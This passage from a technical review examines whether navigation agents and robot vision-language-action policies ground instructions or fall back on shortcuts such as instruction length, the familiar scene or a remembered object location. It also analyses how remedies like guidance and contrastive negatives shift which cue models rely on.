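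Instruction length could hardly help an agent in R2R, because the routes vary so little in length. An agent that followed the right route and always stopped after five steps would never be more than one step off, which is usually close enough to count as success. Ku and colleagues tested a simpler agent that took the correct first step, went straight ahead, and stopped after the dataset's average number of steps. It succeeded on 27.2% of R2R routes and 13.7% of RxR routes. RxR's routes vary much more in length, so an agent there has more to gain from any clue to how long a route is.

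### Experiments that change the length

*BabyWalk* (2020) joined R2R routes end to end and joined their instructions in the same way, so longer instructions go with longer routes. It reports how far three agents walked. The BabyWalk agent trained on pairs of joined routes. The other two share an architecture and trained separately on each dataset, one with a reward for reaching the goal and the other with a reward for staying on the described path.

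| Routes joined | Mean words | BabyWalk agent | Rewarded for goal | Rewarded for path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 9.6 m | 11.1 m | 10.2 m |
| 2 | 58 | 19.0 m | 12.3 m | 26.4 m |
| 3 | 91 | 28.7 m | 11.8 m | 28.0 m |
| 4 | 122 | 39.9 m | 12.4 m | 42.3 m |

The BabyWalk agent walked almost exactly a third of a metre per word at every instruction length. This follows from the agent's design rather than from reliance on length. It splits the instruction into short segments and carries them out in turn, so more text means more segments. Walking further was also correct, since the routes really were longer. The agent rewarded for reaching the goal often took short cuts and walked about 12 metres however long the text was, so long instructions do not automatically make an agent walk further.

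In *ULN* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2022), annotators shortened R2R instructions to a single sentence that named the destination but left out the route. Agents walked farther with these instructions, whereas they should have stopped early if they judged distance by instruction length. Recurrent VLN-BERT's average path rose from 12.1 to 13.2 metres, and HAMT's from 11.5 to 13.4 metres. Their success rates fell by almost half, from 61.4% to 32.7% and from 66.2% to 35.1% respectively.

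This result is weak evidence against reliance on length. The agents were trained on R2R, where length is least useful as a cue. The short instructions came from about 1,600 of the longest ones in the validation set, so their routes may have been longer than average. An agent with no description of the route may also wander, which would hide any tendency to stop early.

The most informative evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' tests with shortened RxR instructions. HAMT usually stopped where the text was cut, but it did so far less often when a direction command was added there. Adding a phrase such as "This is your destination" raised its probability of stopping from 0.65 to 0.72. Both additions are only a few words long, so HAMT was responding to their content and not just their length.

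HAMT's probability of stopping also stayed roughly level across short and long routes, so it had not simply learned to stop after a typical number of steps. It could still have learned a typical number of words per step, because the researchers shortened the text and the route together. EnvDrop with CLIP features was less consistent, stopping less reliably on routes of more than about sixteen steps.

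Words about stopping may even mislead an agent when they come too early. *Sub-Instruction Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2020) used pairs of joined R2R routes, which left the first instruction's "stop" in the middle of the text. The paper suggests that this may confuse agents and recommends removing the phrase. An agent that used only the instruction's total length to decide when to stop would not be affected.

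### A test for substitution by length

No published experiment seems to have measured how much agents rely on instruction length before and after a grounding remedy. The claim that they fall back on length when a remedy discourages other cues is therefore a hypothesis, and the results for HAMT give little reason to expect it.

Padding would test it directly. Researchers could add sentences that have no bearing on the route, such as remarks about the weather, and measure how much further the agent walks:

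c = (steps with padding − steps without padding) / words added

An agent that ignores length would have a c of about 0. One that relied on length alone would have a c of about 0.08 on English RxR, or two extra steps for 25 extra words. The padding should come at the beginning, because an agent may treat whatever comes last as a reason to stop or continue. Repeating a sentence is less suitable, since the agent might reasonably carry out "turn left" twice. As a control, the same remarks could replace existing ones, leaving the length unchanged.

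Researchers would have to run this test on several training runs of the same agent, with and without the remedy. If substitution occurred, c would rise and the other changes that define substitution would appear. Researchers could rule out exposure by measuring c before the remedy with the discouraged words masked.

RxR allows a rougher version of this test without writing new instructions. Most of its English routes have one instruction from the United States and two from India, and the American instructions are about 50% longer. If an agent consistently walks further with the longer instruction for the same route, it may be relying on length. The instructions also differ in content, so a positive result would still need confirmation from the padding test.

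## Robot policies that recall a location from the instruction

Robot policies are well suited to direct tests of grounding because researchers can move any object in a simulated scene, which they can't do in the photographs that most navigation datasets use. Several groups have also run the same policy with and without a remedy, a comparison that most of the navigation studies lack.

The tests reveal two shortcuts. With the scene shortcut, a policy performs the task it associates with the scene, regardless of the instruction. With the instruction shortcut, it uses the instruction to recall where the named object was in training and moves the arm there, even if the object has moved. Giving the instruction more influence should weaken the scene shortcut but could strengthen the instruction shortcut.

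### Two tests for six policies

Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks, in which the robot must put a named grocery item into a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a reach if it closed on the requested object. This separates choosing an object from handling it, since an arm can go to the right object and then drop it.

In the first test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the object's training place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object. The sixth, π0.5, made the 42 reaches mentioned earlier but still went to the training place in 121 of 200 episodes.

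In that test, both shortcuts lead to the old place. In the second test, Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged but requested a different object. They chose scenes in which three places differed: the place used in the scene's usual task, the place where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes, and the place where it stood now. The table shows where the gripper first closed, leaving out the few times it closed somewhere other than these three places.

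| Policy | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

No policy reached the requested object in more than 1% of episodes. The first three policies mostly followed the scene, and the three π policies mostly went where the requested object had been in training. If the researchers had checked only whether a new request changed the movement, the π policies would have looked responsive to language.

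These results seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that π0.5 usually went for the original object after the request changed. The layout of LIBERO-Object may explain the difference. Each task puts its target in one of two fixed positions, so the original object can stand where the new one stood in training. In that case, both shortcuts lead to the original object. Zhang and colleagues used only scenes in which the shortcuts lead to different places.

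In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined what the arm does when it fails. They labelled 381 runs of π0.5 in which they had changed the scene or the instruction. The arm repeated the original task in 52% of the runs, carried out another task from the training data in 15%, followed the change at least approximately in 27%, and showed no coherent movement in 4%. GR00T-N1.7, another VLA, followed the change in 14%.

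When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it, so it was not simply replaying fixed coordinates. In nine runs they combined a swap with a small shift, and every time the arm adjusted to the shifted position of the wrong object, which stood in the requested object's old place. The arm apparently used the instruction to select a destination and vision to correct its approach.

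A policy can also recall a movement from a word, instead of a place. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested the colour words described earlier alongside the words "top" and "bottom". All the objects and positions had appeared in training, so the arm had already learned the necessary movements. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each policy picked the correct object out of two.

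| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6 could have earned its perfect score with the spatial words without grounding them, because a movement triggered by the word "top" alone would be correct whatever object is there. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object, which was the red one in the colour test. π0.5's arm often stalled, and the paper suggests that the learned movement and the sight of the object pushed it in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

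### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Because π0.5 sometimes reached moved objects, Zhang and colleagues asked whether it could locate them more often than its movements suggested. They first measured its attention, the weights that determine how much one part of a model draws on another. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to the bottle's new position in the image rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, this attention was 6.4 times the average for the image, but 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In the four other policies they measured, it was 0.8 to 1.5 times the average.

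All three π policies start from PaliGemma, a vision-language model that has this pattern before any robot training. General robot training removed the pattern from π0 and π0-FAST but not from π0.5, so the later fine-tuning on LIBERO did not cause the difference.

The model could attend to the bottle without using it to guide the arm, so the researchers tested this by blocking connections inside the model while leaving the images and instruction unchanged. The instruction can affect the arm by two routes. On the image route, the model's representation of the image incorporates the instruction, and the action module uses that representation. On the direct route, the action module uses the instruction itself. The researchers cut each route in 200 episodes with swapped objects.

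| Route cut | Reaches to the moved object | Closes at its training place | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(Completed tasks can exceed reaches because the reaches leave out the two tasks in which the moved object stood at another familiar place.)

With the image route cut, π0.5 never reached the moved object, so it had been using the sight of the object to some extent. Cutting the direct route more than doubled the number of reaches. The same instruction was therefore directing the arm to the object through the image route and to the object's old place through the direct route. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route cut and in 213 of 250 with the image route cut. Ordinary demonstrations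 and tests therefore give little reason to prefer one route over the other.

This is the opposite of shortcut substitution. After the direct route was removed, gripper closes at the training place fell by 58, while unambiguous reaches rose by 35 and closes on the object in the two ambiguous tasks rose by 26. Closes elsewhere fell only from 38 to 34, so there is little sign that another shortcut replaced the first.

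By contrast, π0's arm still went to the old location in 198 of 200 episodes when the direct route was cut. When the image route was cut, the gripper closed 72 times at the other position that LIBERO-Object uses for its targets. The requested object was there in 31 of those cases, all in the two ambiguous tasks. Here the arm replaced one familiar location with another, although the cut was a diagnostic, not a remedy. Suppressing a shortcut seems to help only if the policy has some grounding to use instead.

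Zhang and colleagues also tested what information the direct route carries. In the orange juice task, they gave the image route the real instruction and the direct route an instruction naming a different object. The gripper then closed at that object's training location in 16 of 50 episodes, but never did so when the direct route received the real instruction or no instruction. This is good evidence that the direct route can carry a remembered location.

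The routes are not fully separate, because the model has already mixed some image information into the instruction by the time the action module uses it. After the direct cut, the gripper still closed at the old place 61 times, which shows that the image or the image route can also lead there. All these tests used one simulated arm, and the researchers cut the routes in only two policies.

### Strengthening the whole instruction

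Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, proposed Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), a form of the guidance at inference described earlier. If a(ℓ) is the policy's movement with the instruction and a(∅) its movement without it, the guided movement is:

a(guided) = a(∅) + ω [a(ℓ) − a(∅)]

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy. Fang and colleagues set ω to 1.5 for π0.5 because larger values eventually make the arm less accurate.

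*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same formula to the scores of possible actions and calls it Residual Semantic Steering (RSS). In its derivation, each score is the sum of an image term and an instruction term. Subtracting the score computed without an instruction cancels the image term, so the steering multiplies only the instruction term.

An instruction term that does not depend on the image cannot be grounding, because it stays the same when the object moves. A less simplified score would have three terms:

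score = V(image) + R(instruction) + G(image, instruction)

V favours the familiar task for the scene, R favours the location recalled from the instruction, and G favours the current location of the named object. If R and G are zero without an instruction, guidance produces V + ω(R + G), which strengthens recall and grounding by the same factor.

Suppose, as an invented example, that V contributes 4 towards the usual place, R contributes 3 towards the recalled place, and G contributes 2 towards the object. Without guidance, the arm goes to the usual place. With ω = 1.5, the strengths become 4, 4.5 and 3, so the arm goes to the recalled place. The instruction shortcut has replaced the scene shortcut, and the arm still misses the object. If the values of R and G were swapped, the same guidance would send the arm to the object.

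Fang and colleagues tested CAG on LIBERO-CF, their set of new but feasible instructions for familiar LIBERO scenes. They recorded whether the gripper ever touched the requested object, and whether it touched the object of the scene's original task. One version of CAG uses π0.5 itself to predict the movement when no instruction is given, and the other uses a separate model trained on images alone. The figures are percentages, averaged over four groups of tasks.

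| | Touched requested object | Touched original object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| With CAG, no extra training | 40.5 | 59.8 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| With CAG and an image-only model | 46.3 | 52.2 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

CAG also increased contact with the requested object for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT's rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.8%, or to 11.3% with the image-only model. Removing the original task's object from the scene helped more. Across the three policies, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% on one group of tasks, which confirms that the policies had been reaching for the familiar object.

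Some of CAG's gain probably reflects grounding. One group of tasks uses objects that never appeared in the LIBERO training data, such as a banana or a coke can, so π0.5 had no LIBERO location to recall for them. Contact with these objects rose from 20.7% to 24.8%, and to 36.4% with the image-only model. However, an arm that goes less often to the original object may touch others by accident, and there was no control for this. Without extra training, completions of the original task fell by 17.4 points while completions of the requested one rose by only 3.6, so the main effect was that the arm more often completed neither task.

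On a real arm, CAG with the image-only model raised contact with the requested object by 9.4 points and task success by 17.2 points on average. The researchers ran ten trials per instruction and varied the objects' positions between trials, which makes a remembered location less useful.

A related training remedy strengthened the scene shortcut. Models for this kind of guidance often learn from data with some instructions randomly left out. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 this way, it touched the requested object in 9.5% of trials on one group of tasks, compared with 39.3% for the standard policy. Contact with the original object rose from 61.3% to 89.3%.

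Zhang and colleagues then ran the version of CAG without extra training on both of their tests, extended to three LIBERO suites. These are the percentages of episodes with a reach:

| | Object suite | Goal suite | Spatial suite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed request, π0.5 | 13.0 | 65.4 | 55.4 | 44.6 |
| Changed request, with CAG | 13.8 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 47.7 |
| Moved object, π0.5 | 22.0 | 75.8 | 90.0 | 62.6 |
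| Moved object, with CAG | 26.6 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 61.1 |

On average, reaching improved slightly for changed requests and worsened slightly for moved objects. This is consistent with CAG trading one shortcut for the other, but the individual suites only partly support that explanation. The gain for changed requests comes almost entirely from the Spatial suite. For moved objects, reaching fell by 9 points on Goal and rose by 4.6 on Object. The Spatial suite is a weak test of moved objects, because even SmolVLA, which never reached a moved object in the Object suite, scored 88.8% there.

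The effect is clearer for single objects. With CAG, reaches to the moved alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's training position. CAG gives less weight to what the policy would do from the image alone, so the extra closes on the butter probably came from the instruction. Reaches to the moved orange juice rose from 14 to 47 of 50. CAG apparently strengthened recall for the soup and grounding for the juice, which is consistent with the three-term score.

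The soup result comes closest to shortcut substitution in these before-and-after tests, but soup is one of ten objects, and nobody measured how much π0.5 relied on each cue. CAG also lowered success on the familiar LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

### Remedies that start from different models

Zhang and colleagues compared CAG with two trained remedies and with their own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). APT trains the action module in advance, and RSS combines the steering formula with its own fine-tuning. The table gives average reaches on the two tests, in percent, and success on the familiar tasks. The familiar-task figures for RSS and APT come from the papers on those methods.

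| Method | Starting model | Changed request | Moved object | Familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | released π0.5 | 44.6 | 62.6 | 96.7 |
| CAG | released π0.5 | 47.7 | 61.1 | 87.7 |
| PSG | released π0.5 | 50.4 | 76.5 | 95.2 |
| RSS | its authors' own fine-tune of π0.5 | 58.8 | 78.7 | 96.6 |
| APT | Qwen3-VL-2B | 50.1 | 54.9 | 96.1 |

APT performs better than π0.5 when the request changes and worse when the object moves, which looks like substitution. Zhang and colleagues write that APT improves performance in the first case and reduces it in the second. But APT builds on a different vision-language model, so π0.5 doesn't show how APT would perform without its remedy. A fair test would compare APT with the same Qwen model trained on the same LIBERO data without the remedy.

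RSS is a better match but still not a clean before-and-after test, because it uses its own fine-tuning of π0.5 and the released π0.5 was trained differently. RSS scores highest on both tests, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that strengthening language only shifts a policy from relying on the scene to relying on a remembered location. Its results are uneven, however. It reached the moved salad dressing in 49 of 50 episodes, while π0.5 never did, but it did worse than π0.5 on moved objects in the Goal suite (66.8% against 75.8%).

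RSS and CAG use the same contrast, and Zhang and colleagues ran both with a guidance scale of 1.5, so much of RSS's 17.6-point advantage on moved objects probably comes from its fine-tuning. Running the fine-tuned model with steering turned off would show how much.

### Adjusting the routes separately

PSG uses the two routes that Zhang and colleagues found in π0.5. The policy generates a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in ten small steps, each in a predicted direction v. At each step, PSG recomputes v with each route blocked. The resulting changes are v_g, the effect of the object's name through the main camera image, and v_d, the effect of the direct route. The guided direction is

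v + a·v_g − b·v_d, with a = 5 and b = 1

This adds five times the grounding effect and removes the direct effect. In the invented example, if the effects added up, grounding would rise from 2 to 12 and recall would fall from 3 to 0.

PSG changes neither the model's parameters nor its inputs, so this is a true before-and-after test. In the Object suite, reaches to moved objects rose from 22.0% to 52.6% and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Reaches rose from 14.0% to 46.4% when tasks that moved the object to another familiar place were excluded. Repeating the test with different random noise gave almost the same gain. The researchers chose a and b partly on episodes they also used for testing, but reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on tasks and starting positions they had not used for that choice.

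Both parts of the correction increased the number of reaches. In a test of 200 episodes, the unmodified policy made 42 reaches. Removing only the direct effect raised this to 75, amplifying only the grounding effect raised it to 89, and doing both raised it to 105.

The gain depends on the policy's existing grounding. Reaches to the moved milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50, but reaches to the moved BBQ sauce stayed at 0. The words "BBQ sauce" drew π0.5's attention to the sauce no more than the names of other objects did, so there was nothing useful to amplify. On π0, PSG produced only 6 reaches in 500 episodes.

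PSG helped less with changed requests, raising reaches from 44.6% to 50.4%, and results for some requests got worse. In the Object suite, for example, reaches to the butter fell from 20% to 0%. The average still rose on both tests, so suppressing the instruction shortcut did not simply send the arm back to the scene's usual task.

### Training with more than one correct movement

Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), by Chen and colleagues, changes the training data so that the instruction alone no longer determines the movement, whereas guidance can only rebalance what a policy has learned. Each training pair combines one instruction with two scenes that require different movements. For LIBERO, the researchers mirrored a scene and its recorded arm path, replayed the mirrored path in the simulator, and kept the runs that succeeded. An additional loss uses both members of a pair in the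 same update.

The new data and loss raised π0.5's success after objects traded places from 36% to 59%, averaged over four suites. Most of the gain came from the data, while the paired loss added 2 to 5 points on three of the suites. With the original demonstrations, success after swaps or changed requests stayed at least 34 points below success on familiar tasks, whether Chen and colleagues used a quarter of the demonstrations or all of them.

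The first version of the Object data mirrored each scene from front to back, and success on the familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The mirrored scene looked too much like the original, with the most visible landmarks in nearly the same parts of the image, so the policy could not determine which of the two movements was right. Mirroring from left to right instead, or shifting the objects as well as mirroring the scene, solved the problem.

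This failure suggests another possible shortcut, in which a policy uses the landmarks to recognise which version of a layout it is in and then recalls the movement for that version. Such a policy would pass many swap tests without locating the named object. Tests on a real arm make this shortcut less likely. With 400 demonstrations for each model, success at positions not used in training rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. This is strong evidence for better use of the scene, unless the new positions were close to the old ones, because π0.5 could already follow shifts of 10 cm.

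The original data for CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, already contained suitable pairs. The paired loss alone raised the share of runs in which the robot completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%.

Fang and colleagues found that even a few demonstrations of alternative tasks help. On a real robot arm, they trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and up to two of each alternative, then tested four alternatives ten times each. The table shows the total successes out of 40 trials.

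| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | With CAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

More varied data and guidance evidently complement each other here, though the numbers are small.

CAST, by Glossop and colleagues, also uses counterfactual labels, which according to its title improve instruction following in VLAs. Zhang and colleagues include it among the training methods that can reduce reliance on shortcuts, but did not test it on moved objects. Better instruction following could come from either grounding or recall.

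### Making the scene a less reliable cue

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tried to weaken the scene shortcut without collecting more data. They trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. A policy with the shortcut performs the task that was paired with the camera angle in training instead of the one in the instruction.

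Policies trained on the same data differed greatly. SmolVLA showed no shortcut, but among its versions built on different vision-language models, the one with PaliGemma showed the strongest shortcut. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, however, SmolVLA had mostly followed the scene, so a policy that doesn't depend on one visual cue can still depend on another.

When Gerigk and colleagues blocked parts of the attention in three of the policies, they found that the image pushed the planned action towards the wrong task in the early layers. In some policies, the instruction corrected this in later layers. Their remedy, task scrubbing, is an auxiliary loss meant to make the instruction the easier cue from the start. A small classifier is trained to identify the task from the image representation, while the image part of the model is trained to make this harder. The representation therefore keeps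 shifting, and the scene becomes a less reliable sign of the task. The researchers report that task scrubbing improved performance with exchanged cues, both in simulation and on real robots, and often eliminated the visual shortcut.

To track the instruction's influence during training, they use a measure called language share:

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

S_L measures how far changing the instruction moves the model's internal representation from one task towards the other, and S_V measures how far changing the visual cue moves it. Like the shares discussed earlier, this one can rise simply because S_V falls.

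Even a real increase in S_L could come from a remembered location. The test with exchanged camera angles changes the view but leaves each task's target where it was in training, so a policy could pass by recalling the target's location from the instruction. To find out whether scrubbing replaces the scene shortcut with the instruction shortcut, researchers would have to move the target as well, and test the same policy trained with and without scrubbing.

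## What negatives and auxiliary losses reward

Task scrubbing makes the scene a less useful cue, but it does not determine which cue the policy will use instead. The same is true of negatives and other auxiliary losses. Each penalises wrong predictions, and a model can lower the penalty with any cue that predicts well. One can therefore work out in advance which cue a remedy favours. The derivations below describe ideal models, and the probabilities in the examples are invented. Experiments with speech, images and captions support parts of the argument, but hardly anyone has tested it on navigation agents.

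### The score an ideal model learns

The loss in VLN-BERT's last training stage has a common form called InfoNCE. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the name and derived the scores that minimise this loss.

Suppose a model sees a path y and several instructions. One of them describes y, and the others, the negatives, come from a pool in which instruction x has probability q(x). Let p(x | y) be the probability that someone describing y would write x. The chance that candidate i is the true one is then

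P(i) = [p(xᵢ | y) / q(xᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(xⱼ | y) / q(xⱼ)]

The loss is lowest when the model's own probabilities match these, so the ideal score is

s(x, y) = log [p(x | y) / q(x)] + c(y)

An instruction scores highly if it is much more likely for this path than among the negatives. The number of negatives does not affect the ideal score. c(y) can take any value because adding the same amount to every instruction's score does not change the comparison.

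VLN-BERT instead compares several paths for one instruction. If the wrong paths are a random sample of all paths, Bayes' rule gives the same ratio, with q(x) now the overall frequency of the instruction, but the free term becomes c(x). A model trained only on altered instructions keeps c(y), which may differ from path to path, so it could recognise the right instruction for every path and still choose the wrong path for an instruction. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), on agents that learn to reach goals, removes a similar offset before comparing actions. Airbert should be less prone to this problem because its training ends with choosing between paths.

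A model could rank the candidates against one another or classify each pair separately as right or wrong. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) shows that ranking gives consistent estimates under weaker assumptions than classification.

### Random paths and swapped directions

Now suppose that each instruction has one landmark word, L, and one direction word, D, and that the two are independent, both given the path and among the negatives. The ideal score then splits into two parts (leaving out the free term):

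log [p(L | y) / q(L)] + log [p(D | y) / q(D)]

Suppose a landmark word such as "piano" fits its true path with probability 0.9 and a random path with probability 0.1, because few paths pass a piano. A direction word also fits its true path with probability 0.9, but it fits a random path with probability 0.5. A fitting landmark word then adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to the score, while a fitting direction word adds only ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59.

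The difference in the loss is just as lopsided. The table gives the lowest average loss a model could reach in this example with one true path and three random ones. VLN-BERT's training also uses four candidates.

| Words the model uses | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1.39 |
| Direction words only | 1.11 |
| Landmark words only | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.34 |

Direction words alone lower the loss by 0.28, but they lower it by only another 0.09 once the model uses landmarks. A model that uses landmarks can therefore ignore directions with little increase in loss, which fits the reliance on nouns that Hahn and colleagues found in path-ranking agents. However, VLN-BERT's wrong paths came from EnvDrop's attempts to follow the instruction, so those paths probably pass many of the named landmarks. That would make landmarks less useful to VLN-BERT than they are here.

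Suppose instead that each negative keeps the path and changes "left" to "right" in the instruction. These negatives depend on the true instruction, so they need a different derivation. Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, prove the general result for negatives made by altering true examples. Applied to a single path, it gives the ideal difference between the scores of the original instruction x and the altered one x′, provided that the alteration is as likely in one direction as in the other:

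s(x, y) − s(x′, y) = log [p(x | y) / p(x′ | y)]

The landmark word is the same in both instructions, so its probability cancels and it contributes 0. The direction word contributes ln (0.9/0.1) = 2.2. The same model would learn to depend on landmarks when the negatives are random paths, and on direction words when the negatives are swapped instructions.

van den Oord and colleagues observed a comparable effect in speech. Their model had to pick the true continuation of a recording from a set of snippets. When the false snippets came from other recordings by various speakers, a simple classifier could identify 57.3% of the speech sounds from the model's representation. When they came from other recordings by the same speaker, it identified 64.6%. The probable reason is that the speaker's voice no longer gave the answer away, so the model had to represent what the person was saying.

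In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) varied the difficulty of the negatives on artificial images with ten possible colours, shapes and textures. With easy negatives, their encoders represented colour well and the other two features poorly. With harder negatives, they represented shape and texture better and colour worse.

They also prove that, under idealised assumptions, an encoder that minimises the loss discards any feature that is the same in the true pair and the negatives. This result is stronger than the cancellation above, which only makes the landmark irrelevant to the loss. But the proof concerns encoders that map each input to a point on a sphere. VLN-BERT scores an instruction and a path together, so its score could be unaffected by a landmark even if the model still represents what the landmark looks like.

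### Mixed negatives

Training often combines several kinds of negative. CLIP is a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. According to *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), a version called NegCLIP compares each image with the captions of other images and an equal number of captions with shuffled words.

In the navigation example, a half-and-half mixture changes the ideal scores considerably. The figures in the second column below are approximate because they treat the direction-swapped instructions as independent draws.

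| What fits the path | Random negatives | Half random, half direction-swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark and direction | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Landmark only | 0.6 | −1.6 |
| Direction only | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Neither | −3.8 | −3.3 |

An instruction with the right landmark but the wrong direction still scores above zero when the negatives are random, meaning that it is more typical of true pairs than of negatives. With the mixture of negatives, an instruction scores above zero only if both the landmark and the direction fit. Mixing therefore weakens the argument that negatives must favour one cue over the other.

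The speech experiment supports this. Adding snippets from the current recording to the mixed-speaker negatives raised accuracy from 57.3% to 64.6%, as much as switching entirely to other recordings by the same speaker. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues trained their scoring model on every kind of altered instruction and path, and it learned to recognise every kind of error.

### Altered text that gives itself away

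Negatives made by changing the words have another weakness. Bayes' rule splits the ideal difference between an original and an altered instruction into two terms:

log [p(x | y) / p(x′ | y)] = log [p(y | x) / p(y | x′)] + log [p(x) / p(x′)]

Only the first term depends on the path. The second term compares how common the two instructions are in general, so a model can learn it from the text alone. For a swap of "left" and "right", it should be close to zero because both versions are ordinary sentences. But if a program turns "exit the bedroom" into "exit the fridge", and the original is a thousand times more common, the second term is ln 1,000 = 6.9, three times the contribution of a fitting landmark in the earlier example.

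One-way alterations add a third term. If a program inserts "not" into correct captions and never removes it, the word marks a caption as false whatever the image shows. Ceylan and Gutmann's loss corrects for this kind of asymmetry, but an ordinary ranking loss does not, so the asymmetry affects the model's score.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which a model must choose between an image's correct caption and an altered one, such as "The grass is eating the horse." Two programs that had access only to the text, one rating plausibility and one checking grammar, took the top score on nine of ten such tasks, ahead of the 17 CLIP models in the comparison.

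Hsieh and colleagues then built the SugarCrepe test. They had ChatGPT write more natural false captions, checked them by hand, and balanced the set so that neither text-only program could do better than guessing. They used the test to re-evaluate versions of CLIP trained with altered captions. In each pair of figures below, the first is for CLIP fine-tuned without altered captions and the second is for the version trained with them.

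| Alteration used in training | Older type of test, same alteration | Closest SugarCrepe test |
|---|---|---|
| Words replaced | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Words swapped | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| Negation added | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

The last row is the most striking, but it compares the least similar tests. SugarCrepe has no captions with added negation, because the word "not" would reveal which captions were altered, so its closest test adds an object or attribute instead. The comparison is fairer for swaps. Training on them raised the score on the older benchmark by 26 points and on SugarCrepe by 5, which suggests that most of the improvement came from recognising altered text, although some of it was real.

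Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, studied caption changes that preserve meaning, such as replacing "next to" with "near". In ordinary training with altered captions, every alteration the model sees makes the caption false. They argue that a model can therefore satisfy the loss just by detecting that the text has changed. To test this, they checked whether models ranked both the original caption and its paraphrase above a false caption. The table shows the results for replaced words, in percent of images.

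| Model | Original above false caption | Original and paraphrase both above | Only one of the two above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| DAC-LLM (altered captions and generated descriptions) | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Their own, false captions only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Their own, false captions and paraphrases | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |

DAC-LLM behaves much as their argument predicts. On average, it scored paraphrases slightly lower than false captions (0.131 against 0.134). Their own model trained only on false captions fits the argument less clearly. It improved on CLIP even when paraphrases counted, and it split the two correct captions slightly less often, though it split them more often than CLIP when the alterations were swaps (25.1% against 21.7%). Models trained on false captions can evidently use the shortcut of detecting altered text, but they can also learn something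 about meaning. Adding paraphrases to training helped modestly with both kinds of alteration.

Newer methods are designed to make altered captions harder to spot. *HNC* (2026) takes the substitute word from something else in the same image and matches how often concepts appear together in true captions. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) joins two images and their captions, then swaps a word between the captions, so the false text contains the same words as the true one. Its training also includes correct captions with the sentences in either order, so a change of order alone doesn't signal an error. A navigation equivalent would swap two landmarks within one instruction and include harmless changes, such as replacing "couch" with "sofa".

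A model might also reject altered paths without reading the instruction, since shuffling the images of a route makes it jump between places that are not next to each other. Hahn and colleagues describe Airbert's version of this task as predicting whether the path is in the correct order, which does not require language. This could be one reason shuffling had so little effect on the use of direction words, but no one seems to have tested a model on shuffled paths with the instruction removed.

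### What a landmark adds to a single step

Sequential agents usually learn by imitation, without negatives. At each step, the lowest average loss an agent can reach equals its remaining uncertainty about the correct action. Write a for the action, d for the direction words, r for the route layout, h for the history so far, and m for the landmark word together with the view of the landmark. The most that m can reduce the loss is

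H(a | d, r, h) − H(a | d, r, h, m) = I(a; m | d, r, h) ≤ H(a | d, r, h)

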